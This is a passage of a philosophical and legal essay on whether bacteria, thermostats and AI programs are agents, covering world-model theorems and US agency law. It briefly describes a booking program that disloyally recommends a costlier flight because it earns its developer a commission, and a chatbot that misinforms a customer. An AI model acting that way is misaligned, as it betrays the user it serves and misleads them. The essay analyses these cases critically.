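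Brancazio and Meyer deny this. They don't find the essential features of cognition in how the droplets are organised or in what they do. On the basal approach, cognition serves an organism's existential needs. They also argue that Batterman and Rice's account doesn't apply, because cognition isn't a single pattern of behaviour like the flow of a fluid. Researchers can still learn from a droplet that has no cognition. For example, if a droplet has no internal representations but does something that was thought to require them, then that behaviour doesn't require them.

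This is a good answer to McGivern, but it also weakens one argument for bacterial cognition. If a droplet can follow a gradient without cognition, then *E. coli* following one is poor evidence that the bacterium has any. The evidence has to come from inside the cell, where biologists have found a process that stores the recent past and affects what the cell does next. Two systems can behave alike but work differently inside, as the table program and the calculating program do.

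The droplets also do badly on the three conditions. Surface tension holds a droplet together, but the droplet doesn't make its own parts, and it hasn't failed at anything if it drifts the wrong way. A droplet could qualify if its movement brought it the chemicals it needed to keep rebuilding itself. Barandiaran and colleagues list a 2007 study of self-propelled droplets among the models that begin to connect an individual's chemistry with its behaviour.

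### Whether bacteria act or only behave

Others agree that bacteria lack cognition but deny that bacteria act. Davidson's view, which Tomczyk takes to restrict agency to human beings, excludes bacteria. But it also excludes O'Brien's cat, so only people who already use "action" to mean intentional action will find it convincing.

Another objection is that if chemistry explains a bacterium's movement, the bacterium itself does nothing. *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* reports that although some models of the cell's internal chemistry use up to 158 differential equations, one or two are often enough to describe the signalling that mainly controls its movement. A biologist can use those equations to predict when the cell will tumble without mentioning goals. But a diver still dives, rather than falls, even if her nerves and muscles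 fully explain how she moves. Likewise, the equations are no reason to deny that the cell swims. They are a good reason not to credit bacteria with beliefs, though, because beliefs would add nothing to the prediction.

Some biologists object that natural selection already explains why bacteria behave as if they had goals. Cells that tumbled at the wrong times left fewer descendants, so, they argue, agency need not be added as a further cause. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers agency as a rival explanation to natural selection. But it doesn't show that bacteria aren't agents, because natural selection also explains why people duck to avoid a blow, and people are agents.

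The remaining objection is that a bacterium has too little control over its movements. It can't choose a direction or hold one for long, because the surrounding molecules keep knocking it off course. Still, by running longer when conditions improve, it reaches places it would rarely reach by drifting. A gliding bird can't control the wind either, but it uses small movements to get where it is going. The bird can also ignore a scent when it isn't hungry. If hunger affected a bacterium's tumbles too, they would be easier to count as actions of the whole organism.

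## Whether success at reaching goals requires an internal model

Knowing a bacterium's chemistry does not settle whether it has cognition. Another approach is to define agents by their behavior alone and ask what a system must contain to behave that way. The strongest result so far, from 2025, shows that an agent competent at a wide range of long-term goals must contain accurate information about the effects of its actions. It doesn't show that such an agent thinks, and it doesn't apply to a thermostat.

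### Definitions that mention no mind

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A "device" description specifies which output follows each input. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the probabilities that device descriptions and agent descriptions gave to what the system actually did. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

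$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The most general version gives more weight to shorter descriptions. A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is a better candidate for an agent. It can play well without searching ahead, and "it wants to win at go" is far shorter than a list of its numerical weights. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, heat it" is about as simple as "keep the room near the setting".

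Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips and goes the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If the mouse instead slipped 75% of the time, heading left would be better, and a mouse that had learned about the change would head left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

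Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method considers only what a system did, so it may count things that succeed by accident, like the rock, as agents. This seems unlikely for the rock, since "it stays put" is a very short device description. But the objection is fair for more complicated accidents, such as a randomly filled table of chess moves that happens to win.

On the causal definition, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't,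 because it no longer adapts. Oddly, this means a program could beat everyone at go without being an agent, though the definition does explain the program's apparent purpose, which came from training.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such verdicts always depend on a choice of reference frame. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions into four and say that each requires a prior decision: where the system ends, which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful, and which changes count as adapting. Kenton's two verdicts on the thermostat illustrate the first decision, since they differ only in whether the boundary includes the designers. The choice of goal is just as open, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be described as having the goal of doing so.

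*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. But a car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and its speed relative to the road is still a fact. The objection has some force for now, because physicists have exact rules for converting between frames, while Abel and colleagues admit they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a rule for choosing one. The objectors' own classification also involves such choices. It puts classical on/off thermostats in a memoryless class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between two settings, in a class with memory.

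### The good regulator theorem

The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby announced their theorem in the title of a 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator gives a response $r$ to each state $s$ of some system, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy:

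$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z) \log P(z)$$

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a coarse copy of it. The original version assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and that this state and the regulator's response fully determine the outcome.

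Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state. If the responses lead to different outcomes, always giving the better one would lower the entropy. If they lead to the same outcome, the second response is an unnecessary complication. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives exactly one response to each state, so $r = h(s)$ for some function $h$.

Suppose, for example, that the temperature outside can be 0, 10 or 20 °C, and a regulator keeps a room at 20 °C by having a heater add 20, 10 or 0 degrees respectively. Each heater setting corresponds to an outside temperature, and "model" in the theorem means only this correspondence.

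Critics think this is too little to be called a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that $h$ could be constant. In a perfectly insulated room, for instance, the best regulator might leave the heater off whatever the weather. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a room that is always at 5 °C has zero entropy. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only regulators that aren't needlessly complex, so it proves less than its title states. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), the proof's premises are also highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

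The most serious problem for anyone interested in cognition is that $h$ contains no predictions. It specifies that the heater should add 20 degrees when it is 0 °C outside, but not what would happen if the heater added 10.

### What a thermostat can be said to believe

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every successful regulator, including those that can't observe their whole environment. An observer first picks a "good set" of states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of combined agent and environment states that lies within the good set and that the two never leave once they are in it. For each internal state $x$ of the agent, the observer then defines

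$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

and interprets the agent in state $x$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states in $\psi(x)$. Virgo and colleagues show that these attributed beliefs change in response to new information as a careful reasoner's would, and that they always imply that the goal is being met.

A thermostat shows how little this can involve. Suppose that a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 23 °C and on at 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Once this cycle is under way, the room is at 21 or 22 °C at any minute when the heater is on, and at 22 or 23 °C when it is off. So

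$$\psi(\text{on}) = \{21, 22\}, \qquad \psi(\text{off}) = \{22, 23\}$$

An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 21 or 22 °C whenever the heater is on. But to say this, the observer needed to know how fast the room warms and cools, and nothing in the thermostat records that. The thermostat can control the temperature without predicting it because each new reading is enough to determine whether the heater should switch. This is true only of simple thermostats, since some modern ones do use prediction.

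Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs may be trivial. Their theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so "believes" the same thing whatever happens. At the other extreme, a detective eliminates suspects as she finds clues, and the beliefs an observer attributes to her would reflect what she really knows. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues therefore do not claim that successful control requires a model in any demanding sense, and they say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent.

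Some people nevertheless use the original theorem to argue that machines are conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) replies that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in the relevant sense, yet nobody concludes that it is conscious. This is a good reply because a model can be necessary for control without being sufficient for experience.

### The world-model theorem

A thermostat can pursue its one goal by reacting to the latest reading. Richens and colleagues consider agents that can take on many goals, some of them with many steps. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, but in the theorem the term means specifically an estimate, with limited error, of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

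The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent always sees the current state. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

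The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is the maximum failure rate. It can have any design and any kind of training, and it needn't satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy alone then determines an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ with

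$$\left| \hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a) \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. For rare events, though, the error can still be large compared with the probability, so an imperfect agent may know very little about them.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two compound goals. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7 on each push. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the robot the following goal: either press the green button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or press the red button and then have it open more than $k$ times. The robot must press a button before its first push. A perfect robot's chances of success are as follows.

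| $k$ | Green: at most $k$ openings | Red: more than $k$ openings | Robot presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

The observer tries each value of $k$ in turn and sees that the robot switches from red to green at 7. Dividing by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, because the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.64 and 0.74. Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145. With 100 pushes, the maximum error falls to 0.046. It is also 0.046 for a robot that has a failure rate of 90% but can handle goals with 1,000 pushes, so even a rather poor agent must encode accurate probabilities if it can plan far enough ahead.

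A second theorem covers "myopic" agents, which pursue only goals that they must reach immediately after their first action. An observer can't use their policies to narrow down any individual probability. If pushing and pulling opened the door equally often, either choice would be optimal, and the agent's choice wouldn't show whether the door opened 1% or 99% of the time. If one worked better, the agent would have to know which one, but nothing else about the door. Like the thermostat, an *E. coli* cell can't be assigned new goals, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it either.

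Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. The average error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience, tested on goals of depth up to 10, and 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps, tested on goals of depth up to 600. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence, so the method seems to work more widely than the proof guarantees. But the experimenters had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore tested whether the procedure could recover that model without access to it, but did not test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

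### Agents that gamble or explore

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent can't avoid needing a model by acting at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. The limit makes sense because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the two buttons, and then did its best, would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choice of button would reveal nothing about the door.

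Below that limit, the robot has to favour the better button whenever the difference is large enough. With a failure rate of 20%, it must press the better button more than half the time if that button's goal has a success probability above 62.5%. In the example, it must favour red at $k = 6$ and green at $k = 8$. At $k = 7$ it needn't favour either button, but it must press green at least about 47% of the time. The observer can still locate the switch, but less exactly.

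Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which Richens and colleagues had listed as a limitation, and uses simpler goals. With ten pushes, the either-or goal about the door covers all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences of openings and failures, and few real agents could handle such a goal. Cifuentes needs only goals that combine two sequences.

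The agent must still choose before it can try anything, and this requirement matters for an older debate. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representations if a machine keeps sensing and acting. Richens and colleagues say their theorem rules out this route to general agents. But a robot that could push the door a hundred times before pressing a button could start out knowing nothing about it. By the time it chose well, it would presumably have stored some result of those pushes, and so acquired a little of the model. Brooks's proposal is therefore more plausible for agents that can learn from their mistakes than for those that must get unfamiliar tasks right the first time.

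Agents that cope with changes in their environment may need to know more. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, for almost all environments that meet its assumptions, one can work out which variables cause which from the policies of an agent that acts optimally under a large enough range of interventions. Handling new goals doesn't require this causal knowledge. A flight-booking program could plan well knowing only that full flights and high fares occur together. If a regulator capped fares, it would also need to know whether high fares had been keeping seats empty or full flights had been pushing fares up. Kenton's definition counts a system as an agent if it would adapt to changes in what its actions do. Meeting this definition implies having a causal model only if the system adapts well to many changes, and a mouse could meet it by adjusting to one change in the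 ice.

### From an extractable model to a thinking agent

The theorem shows that someone could work out the robot's world from its choices, but not that the robot represents that world. Like the table program that books flights, a robot could look up every response in a table and still make the same choices as one that stores the number 0.7 and calculates with it. The observer would extract the same model from both, but a realist about representation would say that only the calculating robot clearly represents the door's chance of opening. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

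The objection that the observer supplies the model, as the observer of the thermostat did, is much less convincing for the world-model theorem. The extraction procedure uses only the agent's choices, and it is the same for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions. It contains no information about sticky doors, so the figure of 0.7 must come from the robot. Unlike the record of past rainfall in a tree's rings, this information shows up in what the robot does.

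Representations can be wrong, and the robot's probability can be too. Suppose somebody oils the door so that it opens 90% of the time, and the robot still switches at 7. At $k = 7$ it presses green, which has a 7% chance of success, when red would have 93%. We would naturally say that the robot is mistaken about the door. But it no longer meets the theorem's standard of competence, so the theorem no longer guarantees that it has a model. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers an agent's own picture of the world, right or wrong, from choices that are consistent with that picture. They acknowledge that this variant assumes from the outset that the agent has a world model, which is what a sceptic doubts. The main theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it can recover only accurate models.

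For stronger evidence, researchers can search a neural network for activity that corresponds to the state of its environment, alter that activity, and check whether the network acts as though the environment had changed. This would distinguish the two robots, at least in principle. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circularity, because expecting a system to adapt sensibly to altered states is nearly the same as assuming that it has a causal model. The warning seems too strong, because the network might not adapt sensibly, and that result would be evidence against its having an internal model.

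Whether the robot thinks depends on what thinking is. The theorem supports the claim that the robot does two parts of cognition in the broad sense, storing and using information, because its policy contains the information and its choices depend on it. The theorem doesn't show that the robot acquired the information itself, even though Richens and colleagues write that agents "must have learned" a model. An engineer could have measured the door and programmed in the right choices, and the proof would still apply. In practice, this possibility matters little for agents that handle thousands of new goals, because nobody could write out all the right choices by hand.

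If thinking means conscious thought, the theorem can't help, because it concerns policies, and a conscious robot and an unconscious one could have the same policy. An observer who asked them both about the door would see both switch at 7 and record 0.7 for each.

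## Whether acting on behalf of someone requires a mind

A travel agent who books a flight pursues somebody else's goal. The customer decides where to go, owns the ticket and bears many of the consequences, so the agent doesn't have to supply everything an action needs. This makes it easier for something without a mind to act on a person's behalf than to act intentionally for itself. A program can carry out a customer's task, and commit her to a contract, without having any experiences. But it needs information about what she wants in order to use discretion well, and a person or company has to answer for its mistakes. US law doesn't class such a program as an agent, mainly because it can't hold rights or owe duties.

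Acting for another person normally has four parts. The representative gets authority from a principal, has a task, uses some discretion in carrying it out, and must answer for how it goes. Some of these parts can be present without the others. A bank's standing order pays a tenant's rent with her authority, but it has no discretion. A neighbour who signs for her parcel without asking does something for her without authority.

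### Hobbes on actors and authors

In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes explains authority by comparing representatives with stage actors. The Latin word *persona* meant a mask, and a representative plays the part of someone else. Hobbes calls the representative the "actor" and the person who owns the actor's words and deeds the "author". Authority is the right to do something, and an author can license an actor to exercise that right for him.

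If an actor makes an agreement with the author's authority, it binds the author as though he had made it himself, but only as far as that authority goes. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing the extent of his authority takes a risk. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone.

Hobbes thought that an author, the person who grants a representative authority, must be able to reason, but that the person or thing represented need not. Guardians can act for children and "madmen", who cannot authorise anything while they lack the use of reason. A rector or an overseer can also represent a church, a hospital or a bridge, with authority from its owners or governors.

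Hobbes doesn't say whether actors need reason, perhaps because all his actors are human. His account allows an actor without a mind as long as it stays within its authority, because the deed belongs to whoever authorized it. If a program books the flight that a customer told it to book, she has bought a flight. If the actor exceeds its authority, Hobbes would hold the actor to the agreement, but a program has no money to pay for a ticket the customer didn't authorize.

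### Standing for someone and acting for someone

*Good Symbolic Representation* traces the idea of symbolic representation to the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who in 1967 distinguished *standing for* someone from *acting for* someone. A flag stands for a nation without doing anything, whereas an ambassador can also act for it.

Pitkin thought that earlier accounts had left out what representatives are supposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that the view she called formalistic considers only how representatives get their position and how others hold them to account. The view has no standard for judging how well they represent anyone. On Hobbes's account, for example, a deputy with unlimited authority represents the voters even if he ignores them. Pitkin herself thought that acting for people means serving their interests and responding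 to their wishes, and that the representative must use some judgement.

A standing order does not meet this last condition. A program that picks one flight out of 200 meets it if "judgement" means using information to choose, but perhaps not if "judgement" means weighing reasons as an adult human does.

The word "representation" can also mislead. Thomas Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, points out that German has separate verbs for acting on someone's behalf (*vertreten*) and portraying something (*darstellen*). A booking program represents its customer in the first sense. If it stores her deadline, it also represents the deadline, in a sense closer to the second. The first does not guarantee the second, since the table program could buy her the right ticket without representing her deadline.

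### Computers as surrogate agents

Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, start from cases where people pursue the interests of others, which they call surrogate agency. A stockbroker buys shares because her client wants them, and a lawyer argues her client's side whatever she thinks of it. People who debate whether computers could be moral agents usually have in mind someone who pursues her own interests within moral limits.

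They find the same structure in computer systems. A client authorises a broker to do a range of things to get some result, and a user runs a program for the same purpose. Both the broker and the program work from information from the person they serve, and both must stay within limits.

Human and computer surrogates also differ. A human surrogate is often responsible for gathering information and keeping it up to date, but Johnson and Powers think the adequacy of a computer's information depends on its program and its user. A client can sue a broker who falls below an accepted standard of diligence. Johnson and Powers suggest developing similar standards for computers, perhaps before anyone uses them as surrogates. They also ask whether a program could "know" when it is appropriate to give a client's private information to a government or a marketing agency.

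Johnson and Powers hold that a surrogate's own desires don't determine what she is trying to achieve. A broker who gets a good price for shares her client wanted to sell has done her job, even if she would have kept the shares herself. They accept that human surrogates have a personal interest in fulfilling their role. But that interest explains why the broker does the work, and programming can explain why a computer does it. This also weakens the objection that AI systems aren't agents because their goals come from outside, since a representative's goals are supposed to come from the person she represents.

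The model is less convincing as an argument that computers are moral agents, which is what Johnson and Powers want to show. A lawyer, unlike a computer, can refuse to hide evidence for a client because she thinks it is wrong. Johnson and Powers also credit artefacts with "a kind of intentionality", whether or not the artefacts are intelligent or conscious, but this doesn't help much. They mean that artefacts are directed at what people can do and how they behave, which is also true of a door handle.

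Lanier, in *Agents of Alienation*, rejects the idea of software agents. He claims that such a program differs from an ordinary filter only in the psychology of its user, who makes herself dumb so that the program will look smart. People do sometimes defer to software only because of its label. But agents and filters also differ in who makes the choice. Someone who sorts flights by price and picks one has made the choice herself. If she tells a program to buy something suitable, the program makes part of the choice, whatever she believes about its intelligence.

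### Loyalty and unclear instructions

A critic of the surrogate model can object that a representative must be loyal and interpret unclear instructions, and that both require understanding.

In law, loyalty is mostly a matter of conduct. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that an agent must put the principal's benefit ahead of its own interests in everything it does as part of the relationship. A broker who dislikes her client can still meet this standard. In theory, the duty saves the principal from listing everything the agent may and may not do.

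A program's conduct can be disloyal too. Suppose it recommends a $450 flight over an equally good $400 one because the more expensive airline pays the program's developer a commission. An investigator could discover this by removing the commission and seeing whether the recommendation changes, without deciding whether the program has feelings about the customer. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) complained that computer science had paid too little attention to loyalty. They now propose including it in the training that aligns AI systems with human values.

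Some tasks need hardly any interpretation. In *Agent*, Reagle (1999) describes software that protects a user's personal data on websites. Alice tells it to release her data only for completing a transaction. If a site requests the data for direct marketing, the software detects the mismatch and can consult Alice. Reagle says this takes only the ability to compare, not intelligence. He expected users to be dissatisfied for other reasons: they might not know what they wanted, or the software might record their preferences badly or get poor results even from preferences it had recorded well.

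Most instructions leave more for the agent to decide. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who hands her assistant a document at 3 p.m. and says it is urgent and must reach an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. She then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had the authority to do this, because a reasonable person who knew what he knew would have believed his employer agreed to it.

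A program could reach the same decision as the assistant by weighing the extra cost against the risk of late delivery. It would need to estimate how much lateness mattered to the employer, who had said only that the document was urgent. This is cognition in the broad sense, and it probably also involves representation, since the program could be wrong about what she wanted. The assistant may imagine her anger if the document is late, but he could make the same choice without imagining it.

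Missing information can often explain bad interpretations too. Desai and Riedl give the example of an AI agent that is told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. To avoid this, the agent would need to have information about what people normally mean by such a request and what they are willing to spend on a cake.

The critic may still feel that understanding is something more than this. Her best evidence would be the range of things that can affect how someone should carry out an instruction. A human assistant might hold back the document on hearing that the office had flooded, even though the instructions didn't mention floods. Descartes would have said that only reason can cope with so much variety. But the assistant's ability to cope with it doesn't show that a program couldn't do the same, or that doing so requires consciousness.

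### Consent and capacity in US agency law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which summarises the US common law of agency, makes agency depend on consent. The principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. Desai and Riedl conclude that a program cannot be an agent in this sense, because software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human.

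A program can print "I agree", but the Restatement accepts outward signs of agreement only from a person. According to Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the Restatement defines persons as individuals, governmental bodies, and organisations or other entities that have the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A company therefore qualifies whether or not it has a mind. The standard for human beings is not very demanding either. In general, a fifteen-year-old can make a binding contract for an adult principal, though she could usually back out of the same contract if she had made it for herself.

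Animals can't act as agents in law even if they have purposes, and the Restatement doesn't exclude them for being mindless. Powell reports that the Restatement's notes cite one case that treated dogs as dangerous weapons in an armed robbery and another that held that nobody can sue a dog. The same notes quote the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought that a cat stalking a bird really has a purpose.

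The Restatement also excludes computer programs, which it calls "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It cites a 2000 article by Joseph Sommer, who gives four reasons why a programmed machine can't be an agent: it owes no duties, nobody can sue it, it has no will of its own because it only follows its programming, and it has no interests of its own.

The points about duties and lawsuits describe the law as it was, and legislatures can change it. Powell disputes the point about the will. He argues that the Restatement's drafters were thinking of simple automated programs, whereas autonomous systems can respond to events that nobody anticipated. If Johnson and Powers are right, a representative doesn't need personal interests. But none of this shows that a program could usefully owe a duty. Desai and Riedl point out that agency law relies on the threat of liability to make agents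 behave properly, and that this threat doesn't work on software because software doesn't fear losing money.

Powell also discusses an indirect route to personhood proposed by the law professor Shawn Bayern. Someone would set up a limited liability company and leave it with no human members, under the control of a computer system. If state law allowed this, the company could hold rights and incur obligations, and the system could act through it without having changed internally. Legal capacity to be an agent is therefore only loosely connected to cognition.

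Cognition matters more to the scope of an agent's authority. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority if she "reasonably believes", based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act. She must hold the belief, and it must be reasonable. A judge could decide whether a program's choice was reasonable by asking what a sensible person would have done with the same information, but whether the program believed anything depends on which account of belief one accepts.

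Apparent authority depends instead on what the other party to the deal believes. Suppose a customer tells an airline that her assistant may book flights for her, and later privately tells the assistant to stop. If the assistant books another flight, the customer may have to pay, because the airline reasonably relied on what she said. The assistant's beliefs don't decide whether she has to pay, so it would make little difference if the assistant were a program.

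### Contracts that no human reviews

Companies used computers to make contracts long before anyone sold AI agents. Fischer (1997), in *Computers as Agents*, describes one company's computer ordering goods when stock ran low, and the supplier's computer acknowledging the order and sending a bill. No human had to be aware of any particular order, which made it hard to apply the traditional idea that contracts require people to agree. Fischer proposed extending agency law slightly so that a computer could bind the company that used it, as a human agent could.

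The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, gets a similar result in a different way. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without a human reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool, despite its name, and hold its user responsible for the results, so the Act doesn't require the agent to consent or believe anything. The computer that ordered more stock would qualify as an electronic agent.

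UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. It uses the term "automated systems" instead of "agents." Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attribution, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to perform it.

It also prevents the other party from relying on something the system did if its user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a customer asks for one seat and her program orders 1,000. If she could not reasonably have expected this and the airline should have known that she didn't, the airline can't hold her to the order. A judge applying this rule would consider what the customer and the airline expected, but not what the program expected.

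### Whose knowledge counted in *Quoine v B2C2*

The outcome of a contract case can depend on what one side knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose mind to examine when computers had made the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine disrupted the supply of market prices to the exchange. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for about 10 bitcoin per unit, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it.

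Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades while they were happening. The court noted that the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. The majority therefore considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price in case the program lacked market data, but not to exploit other people's mistakes, so Quoine's argument failed. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he concluded that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error.

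The majority's approach makes sense for a program whose author chose the fallback price himself. It would be harder to apply to a flight-booking program based on a language model because the people who trained the model did not write its individual responses and knew nothing about the customer. Lord Mance's test would be easier to apply because it doesn't require anyone to have had the relevant thought in advance. Neither approach treats the program as having knowledge of its own.

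### Disputes over AI agents

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to give it to him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a Canadian civil tribunal that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". Desai and Riedl report that the tribunal rejected this argument. It would have been a strange defence even if a human employee had given the information, because companies are regularly held responsible for what their staff tell customers.

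The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists several kinds of responsibility that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished. In his terms, the chatbot was causally responsible for the customer's mistake, and the airline bore the liability. Hart's "capacity responsibility" requires the ability to understand and control one's conduct. It matters in deciding whether a chatbot is morally to blame, but the tribunal did not have to consider it.

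An essay in Communications of the ACM recommends giving sufficiently sophisticated programs the status of legal agents to protect the people who use and deal with them. But Air Canada's customer won his case without any such change, and the status might even leave people worse off. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. Making the program the agent might therefore leave the same gap as Hobbes's account, with nobody having to pay for the program's most unexpected actions.

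Kolt disagrees with Desai and Riedl less than their terms suggest. He describes AI agents as "not mere tools, but actors", while Desai and Riedl call them tools. But Kolt uses agency law to identify problems, such as a program that passes part of its task to other programs, without examining whether the law formally applies. All three also agree that penalties may not influence software. Kolt wants rules that divide liability among the people who design, operate and use AI agents. Desai and Riedl put more trust in technical limits, because an interface between two computer systems can refuse an action that the user has not authorised. The Mastercard check on Booked AI's ticket purchase was one such limit.

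Recent US rulings also concern people and companies more than programs. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. A federal court in California held in 2024 that the company itself could count as an agent of the employers who used the software to reject candidates. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants.

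Another Californian case concerned Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026, a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity because Amazon had not given permission, even though its customers had. Perplexity appealed. If the judge's reasoning is right, a principal can authorise a program to act for her but can't give it access to somebody else's computers. United Airlines could make the same argument for its ban on booking programs.

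### A ticket to Portland

Suppose that a woman in New York wants to go to Portland. There is a Portland in Oregon and another in Maine. At the bus station, she presses the button marked "Portland" on a vending machine, which prints a ticket to Portland, Maine, the only Portland the buses serve. Her instruction is ambiguous, but the machine has only one response to that button and can't use any information about her. It also makes more sense to say that the machine acts for the bus company than for her.

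She might instead type "Book me a flight to Portland on Friday" into the flight-booking program. The program can check her calendar, where it finds a meeting in Oregon the following week, and it estimates that she means Oregon with a probability of 90%. It could book that flight or ask her first. Let $p$ be the probability that its best guess is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong ticket and $c$ the cost to her of answering a question. Asking is better on average if

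$$(1 - p)\,L > c$$

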